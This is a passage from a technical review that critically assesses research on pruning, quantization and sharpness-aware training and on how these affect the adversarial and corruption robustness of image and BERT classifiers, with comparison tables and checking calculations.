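Feng and colleagues study the pruning of individual weights and claim that moderate sparsity makes a network more robust while extreme sparsity makes it less so, because two effects compete. They base the benefit on a 2018 theorem by Guo and colleagues, which shows that deleting weights at random, without changing the others, lowers an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant. They attribute the harm to the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Extreme pruning can leave entire rows or columns of zeros, which makes the smallest singular value zero and the condition number infinite.

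They connect the two effects with the inequality

½ · L / ‖W‖ ≤ cond(W)

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin between two classes. They infer that the condition number must rise sharply as pruning shrinks ‖W‖. But their derivation treats the network as a single matrix, and for a single matrix L is at most 2‖W‖. The left side is therefore never more than 1, and no condition number is less than 1. The inequality holds however much one prunes, so it cannot show that pruning raises the condition number.

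A matrix with a high condition number also does not necessarily magnify attacks. A matrix with 99 singular values of 1 and one of 0.001 has a condition number of 1,000 but never makes an input change longer. The concentrated matrix magnifies some changes fivefold, but its condition number depends on the definition. It is infinite by Feng and colleagues' definition and 1, the best possible value, by that of Savostianova and colleagues, who count only the non-zero singular values. A row of zeros also makes Feng and colleagues' number infinite, even though deleting the inactive unit would give a smaller matrix with the same effect.

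Feng and colleagues' method, TSCNC, removes the weights that matter least to the robust loss and adds a penalty on log(τ + ‖W‖_F²) for each layer, where τ is a tiny constant. They call this a condition-number constraint, but its gradient is proportional to W, so on its own the penalty would shrink every singular value by the same factor and leave the condition number unchanged. The lower condition numbers they report during training must come from how the penalty interacts with the rest of the objective.

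Whatever the mechanism, the penalty had a large effect on a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with HYDRA and MAD for comparison:

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---:|---:|
| HYDRA | 49.2% | 47.5% |
| MAD | 49.5% | 47.6% |
| TSCNC without the penalty | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| TSCNC | 54.1% | 53.5% |

Between 90% and 95% sparsity, robust accuracy fell by 4.3 points without the penalty but only 0.6 points with it. This supports controlling the size of the weights in very sparse networks, but it doesn't separate the effect of smaller weights from that of better conditioning.

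The evidence that moderate sparsity helps is weaker. Feng and colleagues report that TSCNC's robust accuracy under PGD rose from 68.68% without pruning to 72.76% at 90% sparsity, while HYDRA's and MAD's fell. Their main results give TSCNC only 57.63% under PGD for the same architecture, dataset and sparsity. The sparsity experiment used plain adversarial training instead of TRADES, but that seems unlikely to explain a 15-point difference. The pruning benchmark also found small losses at 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10. The claim that extreme sparsity hurts fits that benchmark much better, but the benchmark does not show that the condition number is the cause.

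### Spreading the weight more evenly

Several remedies limit concentration while still compressing the network. Savostianova and colleagues train each layer as a product USVᵀ, where S is a small square matrix, and keep all the singular values of S within a narrow band around a chosen value s. They report that this greatly reduces the resources needed for training while matching or improving the full model's clean and robust accuracy. But singular values that are close together can still all be large, so the choice of s also matters.

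*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) penalizes poor conditioning of S instead of using a fixed band. In one VGG16 layer of rank 64, ordinary low-rank training produced singular values from 0.82 to 2.78, a ratio of 3.4, and the penalty made them much more even. Because S is small, the penalty adds little computation to training.

Barsbey and colleagues tested three changes based on their bounds:

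- They pruned every layer to the same ε instead of removing the same share of filters from each, so layers with evenly spread weight kept more filters.
- During training, they penalized the variance among the largest 5% of filter norms in each layer, which reduces the spread without making the network less compressible.
- They penalized alignment between the dominant directions of neighbouring layers.

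The first two together preserved more clean and robust accuracy under pruning, and the third made compressible networks more robust. Barsbey and colleagues doubt that such changes can eliminate the danger, and recommend combining moderate pruning or factorization with quantization or distillation.

They also found that HARP and another method, grouped kernel pruning, produced networks with lower l-infinity layer norms than simpler pruning did. The HARP comparison is hard to interpret because HARP uses adversarial training, while the simpler method's networks were trained on unmodified images. Grouped kernel pruning uses no adversarial training, so that can't explain its lower norms.

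### Would a flatness measure detect the sensitive directions?

Neither Barsbey and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues measure sharpness. Feng and colleagues include the Hessian only in a formula for choosing which weights to prune, and they drop the term that contains it. Extending the two-matrix example gives a partial answer.

Let a model multiply the clean image x, which has 100 entries of 1, by a diagonal version of either matrix W. It then combines the results using output weights c, which have length 1 and point in the same direction as Wx. Both versions output 10. If 10 is also the target and the loss is half the squared error, the measures are as follows:

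| | Even matrix | Concentrated matrix |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean loss | 0 | 0 |
| Robust loss, attack of length 0.5 | 0.125 | 3.125 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 200 | 200 |
| Worst-case rise in clean loss, each layer changed by up to 1% of its norm | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ‖W‖² tr(H) for the matrix layer | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Relative flatness of the matrix layer | 100 | 2,500 |
| Worst-case rise in robust loss, same weight changes | 1.26 | at least 3.5 |

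Most of the clean-loss measures are identical, but the robust loss differs by a factor of 25. Changing W by V changes the output by c·(Vx), which depends on the image x and the output weights c but not on W. The flatness of a layer's weights therefore may not reflect how much that layer magnifies its input. In a deeper network, changing an early layer also changes the input to later layers, so flatness in the early layers can reflect magnification in later layers, but not in the first layer.

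Full relative flatness is an exception, because it includes the scalar products between the rows of W. If the first layer is an ordinary weight matrix, its relative flatness for one image equals ‖x‖² times the trace of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. This measures curvature around the input, which is much more directly connected to attacks. The simplified version that Walter and colleagues use, ‖w‖² tr(H), loses this information. With cross-entropy loss, even the full measure shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

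The flatness of the robust loss also distinguishes the two matrices, because the attack acts along the sensitive directions. But in this example the robust loss alone distinguishes them, and measuring it doesn't require changing the weights.

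## Flat training before and after compression

Even if flatness does not stop attacks directly, it could help a network keep the robustness it already has when compression changes its weights. Suppose compression moves the weights from w to w + d, and the gradient of the loss at w is close to zero. The loss then rises by about

½ dᵀHd

where H is the Hessian at w. The rise depends on the curvature along d and on the square of d's length.

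The formula estimates the threat to clean accuracy when applied to the clean loss, and the threat to robustness when applied to the robust loss. The second estimate is only rough because the robust loss has kinks. SAM should therefore protect clean accuracy, while AWP is the more natural choice for robustness.

### How far compression moves the weights

A simple calculation, not from any of the papers, extends the earlier estimates of these distances. It again assumes that the weights are normally distributed with mean zero, and it expresses the length of d as a fraction of the layer's norm.

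Suppose pruning removes a fraction s of the weights, namely those within t standard deviations of zero. Their share of the layer's squared norm is

s − 2t·φ(t)

where φ is the standard normal density. For s = 0.8, t is 1.28 and the share is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. The square root is 0.59, so pruning moves the layer by 59% of its norm. For quantization, suppose b bits divide the range from −4 to +4 standard deviations into 2ᵇ − 1 equal steps. The typical rounding error is then the step size divided by √12.

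| Compression | Distance moved | Predicted rise in loss (8-bit rounding = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8-bit rounding | 0.9% | 1 |
| 4-bit rounding | 15% | 290 |
| Removing the smallest 50% | 27% | 870 |
| Removing the smallest 80% | 59% | 4,300 |
| Removing the smallest 90% | 75% | 6,800 |

The last column assumes the same constant curvature along every d. That is reasonable when the weights move by 0.9% of their norm, but there is little reason to expect second derivatives at w to describe the loss after the weights have moved by more than half their norm. Local flatness should therefore be much more informative about mild quantization than about heavy pruning.

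Flatness could be more useful for pruning than these distances suggest, for two reasons. First, deleting a single weight wᵢ raises the loss by about ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ², so a network may tolerate heavy pruning if its loss is flat with respect to its small weights, even if it is steep in other directions. Second, many methods prune gradually. Removing the smallest 10% of weights moves a layer by only about 2%, and training between rounds lets the remaining weights adjust.

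### What SAM does for clean accuracy

The early evidence on flat training before compression comes from language models. In *Train Flat, Then Compress*, Na, Mehta and Strubell (2022) fine-tuned BERT with the Adam optimizer, with and without SAM, and then compressed it in several ways. They used eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark and SQuAD, a question-answering test.

Their 8-bit experiment is the cleanest, because they did no training after quantization. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the nine tasks, averaged over three runs:

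| Task | Adam, full precision | Adam, 8-bit | SAM, full precision | SAM, 8-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 84.4 | 78.2 | 84.7 | 83.5 |
| RTE (the same question, less data) | 67.6 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 65.7 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 89.6 | 86.8 | 91.2 | 89.4 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 60.5 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 54.9 |
| SQuAD | 89.2 | 80.1 | 89.2 | 84.9 |

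The SAM models lost fewer points than the Adam models on all nine tasks, an average of 2.2 compared with 4.7. This is good evidence that SAM helps a model tolerate mild quantization, although the scheme also rounded activations, and flatness in the weights does not directly measure sensitivity to that rounding.

It is less clear that the model survives because it stays inside the flat region that SAM created. SAM's radius was 0.05 for all the weights together. BERT has about 110 million weights, and if their typical size is 0.04, the weight vector has a length of about 420. Rounding that changes this vector by 0.9% moves it 3.8, about 75 times SAM's radius. But SAM steps in the steepest direction, while rounding errors point in nearly random ones, so SAM's short step could raise the loss as much as a far longer rounding step.

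The pruning results are harder to interpret. In the main experiment, Na and colleagues removed 10% of the original weights per round, reset the surviving weights to their values before fine-tuning, and trained again. SAM improved test scores on all nine tasks by 0.7 to 2.4 points, at sparsities between 40% and 90%. But the reset discards the flat minimum after every round and keeps only the mask, so the gain can't come from the weights moving a short distance within a flat region. Without the reset, SAM's scores differed from Adam's by −1.0 to +0.8 points.

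SAM may instead have helped by leading to a better choice of weights to keep. On RTE at 60% sparsity, networks trained with Adam scored 70.2% with a mask found using SAM and 63.7% with a mask found using Adam. On three other tasks, the SAM masks improved scores by only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

Na and colleagues also pruned fine-tuned models in one step with no further training, which tests the flatness argument more directly. On four tasks, models trained with either optimizer lost no noticeable accuracy until at least about 30% sparsity, and the SAM models kept their full accuracy to higher sparsities. Assuming normally distributed weights, removing 30% of them changes a layer by about 12% of its norm, slightly less than 4-bit rounding does.

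A model does not need low sharpness on this measure to compress well. On MRPC, the SAM model was slightly sharper than the Adam model at two of the three neighbourhood sizes, yet it lost less performance when quantized. Stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points in training, also beat Adam after pruning on all eight GLUE tasks, although its pruned models were sharper than Adam's on four of them at the middle neighbourhood size.

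None of these scores measures adversarial robustness. Na and colleagues say they did not rigorously test robustness to changes in the data. In preliminary behavioural tests, which included typing errors, they found that many models with high task accuracy were vulnerable to simple changes. They did not compare SAM with Adam on these tests.

### Flatness during quantization

Other researchers use SAM while simulating low precision during training, so that the weights can adapt to the rounding. *Sharpness-aware Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* applied this idea to image models, and *SQuAT* (2022) combined SAM with quantization-aware training for BERT. *Bilateral Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Flatter Minima* (2024) quantized the weights and activations of ResNet-18 and MobileNetV1 to 4 bits. On CIFAR-10, SAM gave higher accuracy than SGD for both networks, and the quantized ResNet-18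 was more accurate than the full-precision model.

The usual rationale for using SAM with quantization is that quantization makes minima sharper and SAM corrects this. *QGen* (2024) disputes that quantization has this effect. On three image datasets, quantized networks looked sharper than full-precision ones under measures that ignore the size of the weights, but flatter under measures that account for it. If this is right, SAM can still help accuracy, but the benefit would need a different explanation.

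These results cover accuracy and flatness but not resistance to attacks, so they do not show whether sharpness-aware quantization preserves robustness. Testing that would require an attack that works despite gradient masking.

### Pruned networks and corrupted photographs

Two image-classification studies do report robustness, but to corrupted or unfamiliar images instead of deliberate attacks. Bair, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks*, propose a method called AdaSAP, which starts from a trained network and has three steps:

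1. For ten epochs, it trains with SAM-style perturbations whose permitted size depends on each channel's importance. The least important channels get the largest perturbations, up to 200 times the limit for the most important, so the loss should become flattest where pruning will cut.
2. It removes channels gradually, a few every 30 training iterations.
3. It fine-tunes the pruned network for 79 epochs with the same perturbation size for every channel.

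Bair and colleagues tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, snow and blur, at five strengths, and on ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs. They trained on neither set. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50. Magnitude pruning removes the channels with the smallest weights, and Taylor pruning removes those with the smallest estimated effect on the loss.

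| Method | Weights kept | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unpruned | 100% | 77.3% | 64.8% | 42.5% |
| Taylor | 20% | 73.6% | 60.6% | 33.9% |
| Magnitude | 20% | 73.8% | 61.4% | 35.3% |
| AdaSAP | 20% | 74.6% | 62.1% | 37.3% |
| Magnitude | 44% | 76.8% | 64.9% | 39.3% |
| AdaSAP | 40% | 77.3% | 64.5% | 41.2% |
| Magnitude | 76% | 77.3% | 65.2% | 40.7% |
| AdaSAP | 77% | 78.3% | 66.1% | 43.2% |

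AdaSAP uses magnitude pruning, so ordinary magnitude pruning is the fairest baseline. AdaSAP beats it by about two points on ImageNet-C. The gain of up to six points in the paper's abstract matches a comparison with an older method, GReg-1, whose clean accuracy was also about 3.5 points lower. AdaSAP also takes longer to train, at about 32 hours compared with 17.

Most of the gain seems to depend on adaptive SAM, which scales the perturbations to the weights and was used for the results above. With ordinary SAM perturbations, AdaSAP reached 35.9% on ImageNet-C at 20% of the original size, only 0.6 points above magnitude pruning with ordinary training.

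An ablation also casts doubt on the third step, which Bair and colleagues call "robustness encouragement". They fine-tuned pruned networks using ordinary SAM, with and without weight perturbations. ImageNet-C accuracy was 35.86% with the perturbations and 35.84% without, while clean accuracy rose from 73.98% to 74.39%. Adaptive SAM might do better in this step, but they did not test the step separately with it.

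The case for flattening before pruning is somewhat stronger, at least for clean accuracy. After pruning to 20% of the original size but before fine-tuning, AdaSAP's network had 46.3% accuracy and the magnitude-pruned one had 43.2%. At 43% and 76% of the original size, AdaSAP led by 0.7 and 1.3 points. At 43%, it led only because it started higher, since it lost 7.5 points to pruning while the magnitude-pruned network lost 4.6. Bair and colleagues do not report ImageNet-C accuracy at this stage, so the comparison cannot show whether flatness before pruning protected robustness.

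Fine-tuning removed most of the difference in flatness between AdaSAP and SGD. In a version of AdaSAP that prunes for speed, the largest Hessian eigenvalue just after pruning was 16.8, compared with 93.8 under SGD. After fine-tuning, the values were 7.7 and 8.2. This is a single comparison using an unscaled measure, but it suggests that flatness before compression may be a poor guide to the final model.

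Ji, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Single-Step, Sharpness-Aware Minimization is All You Need*, apply SAM to networks that are sparse during training. Some of these networks keep one mask throughout, while others change it as they learn. Their method, S²-SAM, avoids SAM's second gradient computation by reusing the gradient from the previous step:

u = w + ρ g_prev / ‖g_prev‖

The network computes its new gradient at u and applies it to w. Since the previous update moved the weights against g_prev, the perturbation moves them in roughly the opposite direction. Reusing g_prev takes little compute, but the perturbation may miss the direction in which the loss now rises fastest. With three sparse-training methods at 90% sparsity on ImageNet, the shortcut was 0.2 to 0.3 points less accurate than full SAM and about twice as fast.

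At 80% sparsity, S²-SAM improved ImageNet-C accuracy for all four methods tested:

| Sparse-training method | ImageNet, without → with S²-SAM | ImageNet-C, without → with S²-SAM |
|---|---:|---:|
| SNIP | 69.7% → 70.6% | 31.1% → 34.9% |
| GraSP | 72.1% → 72.7% | 32.2% → 35.2% |
| MEST | 75.7% → 76.4% | 33.9% → 37.0% |
| RigL | 74.6% → 75.4% | 33.7% → 36.8% |

The gains on corrupted images are about four times as large as those on clean ones, so better clean accuracy cannot fully explain them. This is the best evidence here that flat training makes sparse networks more robust to natural corruption. The experiment does not test whether flatness before compression predicts what survives, because it does not compress a finished dense network.

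Ji and colleagues also plotted the loss around their networks. It became rougher as sparsity increased and smoother with S²-SAM, as measured by a roughness coefficient from a 1962 paper on the texture of physical surfaces. But Piras and colleagues found that the worst-case robust sharpness of HARP networks fell as sparsity rose from 80% to 99%. Whether sparse networks are sharper therefore depends on the measure, the loss and the pruning method.

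Neither study ran an adversarial attack. Yoo and Yoon's results for PixMix show that a network can handle corrupted images well and still be vulnerable to pixel changes optimized to fool it.

### Does flatness in the weights survive pruning?

He and Chen (2026), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, argue that pruning a SAM-trained network can undermine its robustness because SAM accounts for small continuous changes to the weights, whereas pruning removes connections. They conclude that training should make the loss flat with respect to the pruning mask. The distances calculated above support the first part of this argument, because heavy pruning moves the weights far beyond any small neighbourhood.

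Their method, C-SAM, first trains a dense network. It then freezes the weights and learns a soft mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each weight or channel. At each step it adds random noise to the mask and penalizes three things:

- differences between the predictions of two noisy masks
- changes in prediction when the image undergoes a chosen transformation, relative to the gap between the top two classes
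- differences between the soft mask and the zero-or-one mask that the final network will use

Another penalty encourages sparsity. Finally, C-SAM fixes the mask and fine-tunes the remaining weights. C-SAM averages over random changes to the mask, while SAM searches for the worst change to the weights. S2AP also aims for a mask around which the loss is flat, but it uses the loss under pixel attacks.

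He and Chen define robustness as stability under one known transformation per dataset. They add smiles to celebrity faces, put a rising sun behind flowers, and blend fog into CIFAR-10 images. For each of 100 test images, they sample strengths of the transformation and estimate the probability that the prediction changes. An image counts as certified if the estimated upper bound on that probability is at most 0.1%. The certificate is probabilistic and covers randomly drawn strengths of one transformation, not every small change an attacker could make.

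The table shows the share of images certified for ResNet-18. The models in the last three rows are 50% pruned. All the models were also trained on transformed images.

| Model | Faces, smile | Flowers, sunrise | CIFAR-10, fog |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unpruned, ordinary training | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| Unpruned, adversarial training | 12% | 32% | 2% |
| Magnitude pruning | 54% | 71% | 51% |
| Magnitude pruning, then S²-SAM | 58% | 72% | 33% |
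| C-SAM | 74% | 88% | 60% |

C-SAM has the highest score among the pruned networks in every column, but the paper's results don't test the claim that motivated it. Testing it would require training one dense network with SAM and another without it, pruning both the same way, and comparing them. The only SAM baseline applies S²-SAM after magnitude pruning. He and Chen left out AdaSAP, which flattens the loss before pruning, because its code was not public.

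The results are mixed even as a test of SAM after pruning. Across three datasets, two pruning levels and three amounts of transformed training data, magnitude pruning followed by S²-SAM had a higher certified score than plain magnitude pruning in nine comparisons and a lower one in the other nine, including all six on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also about six to eight points lower, so the two baselines may have differed in more than flatness.

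The direct evidence for flatness over masks is an ablation on the face dataset. Removing the penalty on differences between noisy masks lowered the certified share from 74% to 68%, a difference of six images out of 100, and left clean accuracy at 82.72%. Removing the penalty tied to the transformation lowered the certified count by eight images. That penalty trains the mask on the same effect that the certificate measures, which gives C-SAM an advantage over baselines that only had transformed images in their training data.

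The paper's headline improvement of up to 42 points is for GoogLeNet, where C-SAM certified 49% of images and magnitude pruning certified 7%, but magnitude pruning had reduced clean accuracy from 67% to 44%. In another headline comparison, C-SAM beat the unpruned networks on faces by 8 to 27 points, but it certified fewer CIFAR-10 images than the unpruned ResNet-18 (60% compared with 80%).

The very low scores for adversarial training show that this kind of robustness has little to do with resistance to small pixel changes. Part of the gap may come from confidence. The certificate requires the largest change in any class probability to stay below half the difference between the top two probabilities. If a network gives the top two classes probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, the limit is 0.10. A transformation that changes them to 0.39 and 0.35 leaves the prediction the same but moves the first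 probability by 0.11, so the image fails the test. A network that starts with 0.95 and 0.03 has a limit of 0.46. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, so they can fail even when their predictions do not change.

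## Flattening the choice of which weights to prune

Piras and colleagues' work on S2AP, their pruning method, comes closest to the experiment needed to test the flatness hypothesis. S2AP extends existing score-based methods, mainly HYDRA and HARP, by flattening the robust loss over importance scores during pruning. Piras and colleagues compare each method with and without this flattening, using AutoAttack at 8/255. C-SAM also perturbs masks, but its tests use known transformations such as fog.

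### Learning which weights to keep

Magnitude pruning assumes that small weights matter least. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, argue that this rule suits ordinary training but performs badly on robust networks, and they let the robust loss choose the weights instead. They start from an adversarially trained network with weights w and look for the pruning mask m that solves

minimize over m the average of L_robust(w ⊙ m), with at most k ones in m

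Trying every mask is impossible. Even a layer of 100 weights has about 17 trillion masks that keep ten of them. HYDRA therefore learns importance scores and keeps the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value. A straight-through estimator updates every score, including those of removed weights. Up to its sign, the gradient for score i is

wᵢ · ∂L/∂ŵᵢ

where ŵ = w ⊙ m are the pruned weights. A removed weight gains importance if restoring it would lower the robust loss, to first order. The weights themselves stay fixed during this search, and adversarial fine-tuning then adjusts the ones that remain.

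The result depends heavily on the initial scores. HYDRA makes them proportional to the pretrained weights, so the search begins with the mask that magnitude pruning would choose in each layer. For a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, this initialization gave 41.7% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD. Random initial scores gave at most 36.8%, and magnitude pruning gave 34.1%.

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, introduce HARP, which also learns how much to remove from each layer. It adds a penalty that is positive as long as the network keeps too many weights:

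max( kept weights / target number − 1, 0 )

The penalty's coefficient starts small and grows in later epochs, so the search favours robustness before it enforces the target size. Each layer must keep at least a tenth of the share of weights that the whole network keeps, which prevents HARP from deleting an entire layer.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested learned layer shares and learned scores separately, using a VGG16 on CIFAR-10. At 99% sparsity, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 46.7% with the layer shares alone, 39.8% with the scores alone and 48.7% with both. At 99.9% sparsity, where the scores mattered more, the corresponding figures were 28.0%, 34.0% and 37.4%. S2AP perturbs only the scores.

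### The S2AP search

Let M(s) be the mask that keeps the weights with the highest scores. S2AP minimizes over s

maximum over z of L_robust(w ⊙ M(s + z)), with ‖zₗ‖ ≤ γ‖sₗ‖ in each layer l

This is the AWP objective with scores in place of weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. Prune the network with the current scores and attack the batch of images with ten steps of PGD.
2. Shift the scores one gradient step in the direction that raises the robust loss, and shorten the shift in any layer where it exceeds the limit.
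3. Compute the gradient at the shifted scores and use it to update them.
4. Undo the shift.
5. Save the scores if their robust loss is the lowest so far.

The search lasts 20 epochs, and the first five omit the shift. The saved scores then determine the final mask. Flatness influences the search, but the fifth step selects the mask with the lowest loss, which may not be in the flattest place. Piras and colleagues then fine-tune the kept weights for 100 epochs with AWP. On CIFAR-10, S2AP lengthened the pruning stage for a ResNet-18 from 3.27 to 3.96 hours.

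The straight-through gradient depends on the scores only through the mask. If a shift leaves the mask unchanged, it also leaves the gradient unchanged, and the robust-loss part of the update is the same as without S2AP. S2AP therefore has an effect only when the shift swaps weights near the cut-off into or out of the mask.

The following estimate is rough and does not come from the paper. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the shift spreads evenly over a layer, then with γ = 0.001, the value for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the shift would replace about 0.08% of the kept weights at 90% sparsity, or roughly 900 of 1.1 million. S2AP thus flattens the loss over masks that differ very little from the current one.

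### Results under AutoAttack

Piras and colleagues trained all the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks for this comparison with TRADES. After pruning and fine-tuning, the ResNet-18s had these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 48.86% | 50.10% | 47.55% | 48.30% |
| 90% | 49.47% | 50.34% | 46.76% | 47.27% |
| 95% | 48.29% | 49.50% | 42.95% | 44.21% |
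| 99% | 42.24% | 42.98% | 36.10% | 37.24% |

Adding a VGG16 and a WideResNet brings the total to 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10. S2AP improved robust accuracy in 23 of them. The average gain over all 24 was 0.7 points, and no gain exceeded 1.3 points. The exception was the WideResNet pruned with HYDRA at 99% sparsity, where robust accuracy fell from 42.28% to 42.01%. Clean accuracy changed little in most cases.

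Many of these gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For the ResNet-18 with HYDRA, all four gains are smaller than the standard deviation of the original method's results. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence, but 23 improvements in 24 comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance.

On SVHN, S2AP helped in 20 of 24 comparisons, but its effect on the WideResNet was erratic. With HYDRA, it lowered robust accuracy from 43.99% to 38.89% at 95% sparsity. At 99%, it raised robust accuracy from 31.24% to 42.43%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.05% to 85.80%. With HARP, robust accuracy rose by 6.8 points at 80% sparsity and fell by 3.7 points at 90%.

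S2AP also raised robust accuracy in all eight comparisons with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, by about 1 to 4 points. The paper gives the perturbation budget as 8/255 for every test, although Zhao and Wressnegger, who supplied the starting network, used 4/255 in their ImageNet training. For a small vision transformer pruned with HYDRA on CIFAR-10, the gains were between 1.0 and 1.4 points at three sparsities of at most 60%. S2AP also gave gains in seven of eight comparisons when whole channels were removed from the ResNet-18 and VGG16.

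### How much comes from fine-tuning

S2AP changes the mask search and also adds AWP to the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned networks differ in two ways. AWP alone can produce a gain of this size. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it raised a dense TRADES network's AutoAttack accuracy by 3.1 points, over four times S2AP's average gain on CIFAR-10. The missing control is a network with the original HARP or HYDRA mask, fine-tuned with AWP.

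S2AP's search generally finds better masks. Piras and colleagues report robust accuracy before fine-tuning, which isolates the effect of the mask. S2AP's mask was more robust in 21 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and 18 of 24 on SVHN. The difference was largest for the VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, where S2AP raised robust accuracy from 24.22% to 36.41% with HARP and from 20.54% to 29.67% with HYDRA.

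Fine-tuning removed most of this advantage. For the same VGG16s, S2AP's lead shrank from 12.2 to 0.7 points with HARP and from 9.1 to 0.9 with HYDRA. Thorsteinsson and colleagues similarly found that adversarial fine-tuning brings very different pruned networks to almost the same robustness. A better mask seems to matter most when the network is not fine-tuned after pruning.

A third pruning method, the robust lottery ticket method, provides another test of S2AP without AWP. It looks for a robust subnetwork inside a randomly initialized network and never trains the weights. S2AP improved the method's robust accuracy in 18 of 24 comparisons, mostly by less than a percentage point.

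On SVHN, the WideResNet results with HYDRA look very different before and after fine-tuning:

| Sparsity | HYDRA, before | S2AP, before | HYDRA, after | S2AP, after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 49.43% | 47.50% | 42.95% | 44.64% |
| 90% | 43.80% | 45.66% | 36.29% | 38.32% |
| 95% | 48.01% | 48.35% | 43.99% | 38.89% |
| 99% | 40.57% | 38.84% | 31.24% | 42.43% |

At 99% sparsity, S2AP's mask was less robust than ordinary HYDRA's before fine-tuning. The S2AP network took its 11-point lead during fine-tuning, when it gained almost four points and the ordinary HYDRA network lost nine. At 95% sparsity, the S2AP network was slightly ahead before fine-tuning and then lost more than nine points.

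Fine-tuning lowered robust accuracy for 15 of the 16 WideResNets on SVHN, counting the HARP networks. Robust overfitting during the 100 epochs could explain this, and AWP might have prevented it in one case but not in the others. Whatever the reason, neither the largest gain nor the largest loss is good evidence about S2AP's choice of mask.

### Whether flatness produced the better masks

The choice of γ may bias the results. Piras and colleagues tried six values between 0.00075 and 0.01 at 90% sparsity and kept the one whose mask had the highest robust accuracy, while the original methods have no γ to choose. If the six settings were equally good and differed only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the best would still look about one point better than the average. Using the same test images to choose γ and to report the final results could therefore inflate the gain.

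However, the results do not show the pattern this bias would produce. The γ they chose at 90% sparsity was used at all four sparsities, so the bias should be strongest at 90%. The average gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.7 points both at 90% and across the other three.

In plots of the search, the largest eigenvalue over the scores is lower with S2AP, with few exceptions. The worst-case rise in robust loss is more informative than the eigenvalue because it includes real swaps. S2AP usually reduced this rise too, but often by only a few percent, and it sometimes increased it.

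If lower sharpness made the masks more robust, larger reductions in sharpness should go with larger gains in robust accuracy. The table shows several cases from CIFAR-10, with sharpness measured at a score radius of 0.0075 and robust accuracy before fine-tuning:

| Network and method | Sparsity | Sharpness, without → with S2AP | Robust accuracy, without → with S2AP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18, HARP | 80% | 0.180 → 0.167 | 48.9% → 49.6% |
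| ResNet-18, HARP | 95% | 0.120 → 0.113 | 49.0% → 48.4% |
| WideResNet, HYDRA | 95% | 0.115 → 0.103 | 47.0% → 46.9% |
| WideResNet, HARP | 99% | 0.081 → 0.085 | 38.9% → 39.9% |
| VGG16, HARP | 99% | 0.076 → 0.075 | 24.2% → 36.4% |

The greatest improvement in robustness came with a 1% reduction in sharpness, while the 10% reduction for the WideResNet brought no improvement. Across all 24 CIFAR-10 comparisons, the rank correlation between the percentage change in sharpness and the change in robust accuracy is about 0.26. If flatness improved robustness, the correlation would be negative. With so few comparisons, 0.26 is compatible with no relationship, but it does not support the idea that flatness at this scale produced the gains.

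Piras and colleagues' other explanation, mask stability, also has exceptions. Once the shifts began in the sixth epoch, S2AP's masks usually stayed closer to the first mask than the original methods' masks did. For the VGG16, however, the original search was often more stable, especially at lower sparsities, yet S2AP still improved final robust accuracy in all eight CIFAR-10 comparisons. A mask can also be stable simply because the search explored less.

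An appendix compares S2AP with a search that perturbs the weights instead of the scores, as AWP does. The results for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again before fine-tuning, are more revealing alongside those of the original methods:

| Method and sparsity | No flattening | Weights perturbed | Scores perturbed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HARP, 80% | 48.88% | 47.32% | 49.55% |
| HARP, 90% | 49.42% | 47.80% | 49.60% |
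| HARP, 95% | 49.04% | 46.91% | 48.43% |
| HARP, 99% | 40.99% | 40.35% | 41.86% |
| HYDRA, 80% | 48.56% | 46.12% | 48.98% |
| HYDRA, 90% | 47.41% | 45.19% | 48.06% |
| HYDRA, 95% | 45.55% | 42.77% | 45.61% |
| HYDRA, 99% | 35.15% | 34.34% | 36.74% |

Piras and colleagues point out that perturbing the scores beat perturbing the weights every time. But perturbing the weights was also worse than no flattening in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 2.8 points, so S2AP's lead over weight perturbation is much larger than its improvement over HARP and HYDRA alone. The weight version might have done better with a different perturbation size, but the result is still evidence that not all flattening during pruning helps robustness.

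S2AP also improved clean accuracy in 15 of 16 comparisons when Piras and colleagues pruned ordinary networks using the clean loss. It may therefore be a better way to search for masks in general, and improve robustness whenever the search uses the robust loss.

### Comparing pruned networks with each other

Piras and colleagues do not report a correlation between sharpness and robust accuracy across their pruned networks. Both tend to fall as sparsity rises, so comparing the original HARP and HYDRA masks at the same architecture and sparsity is fairer than pooling all the networks.

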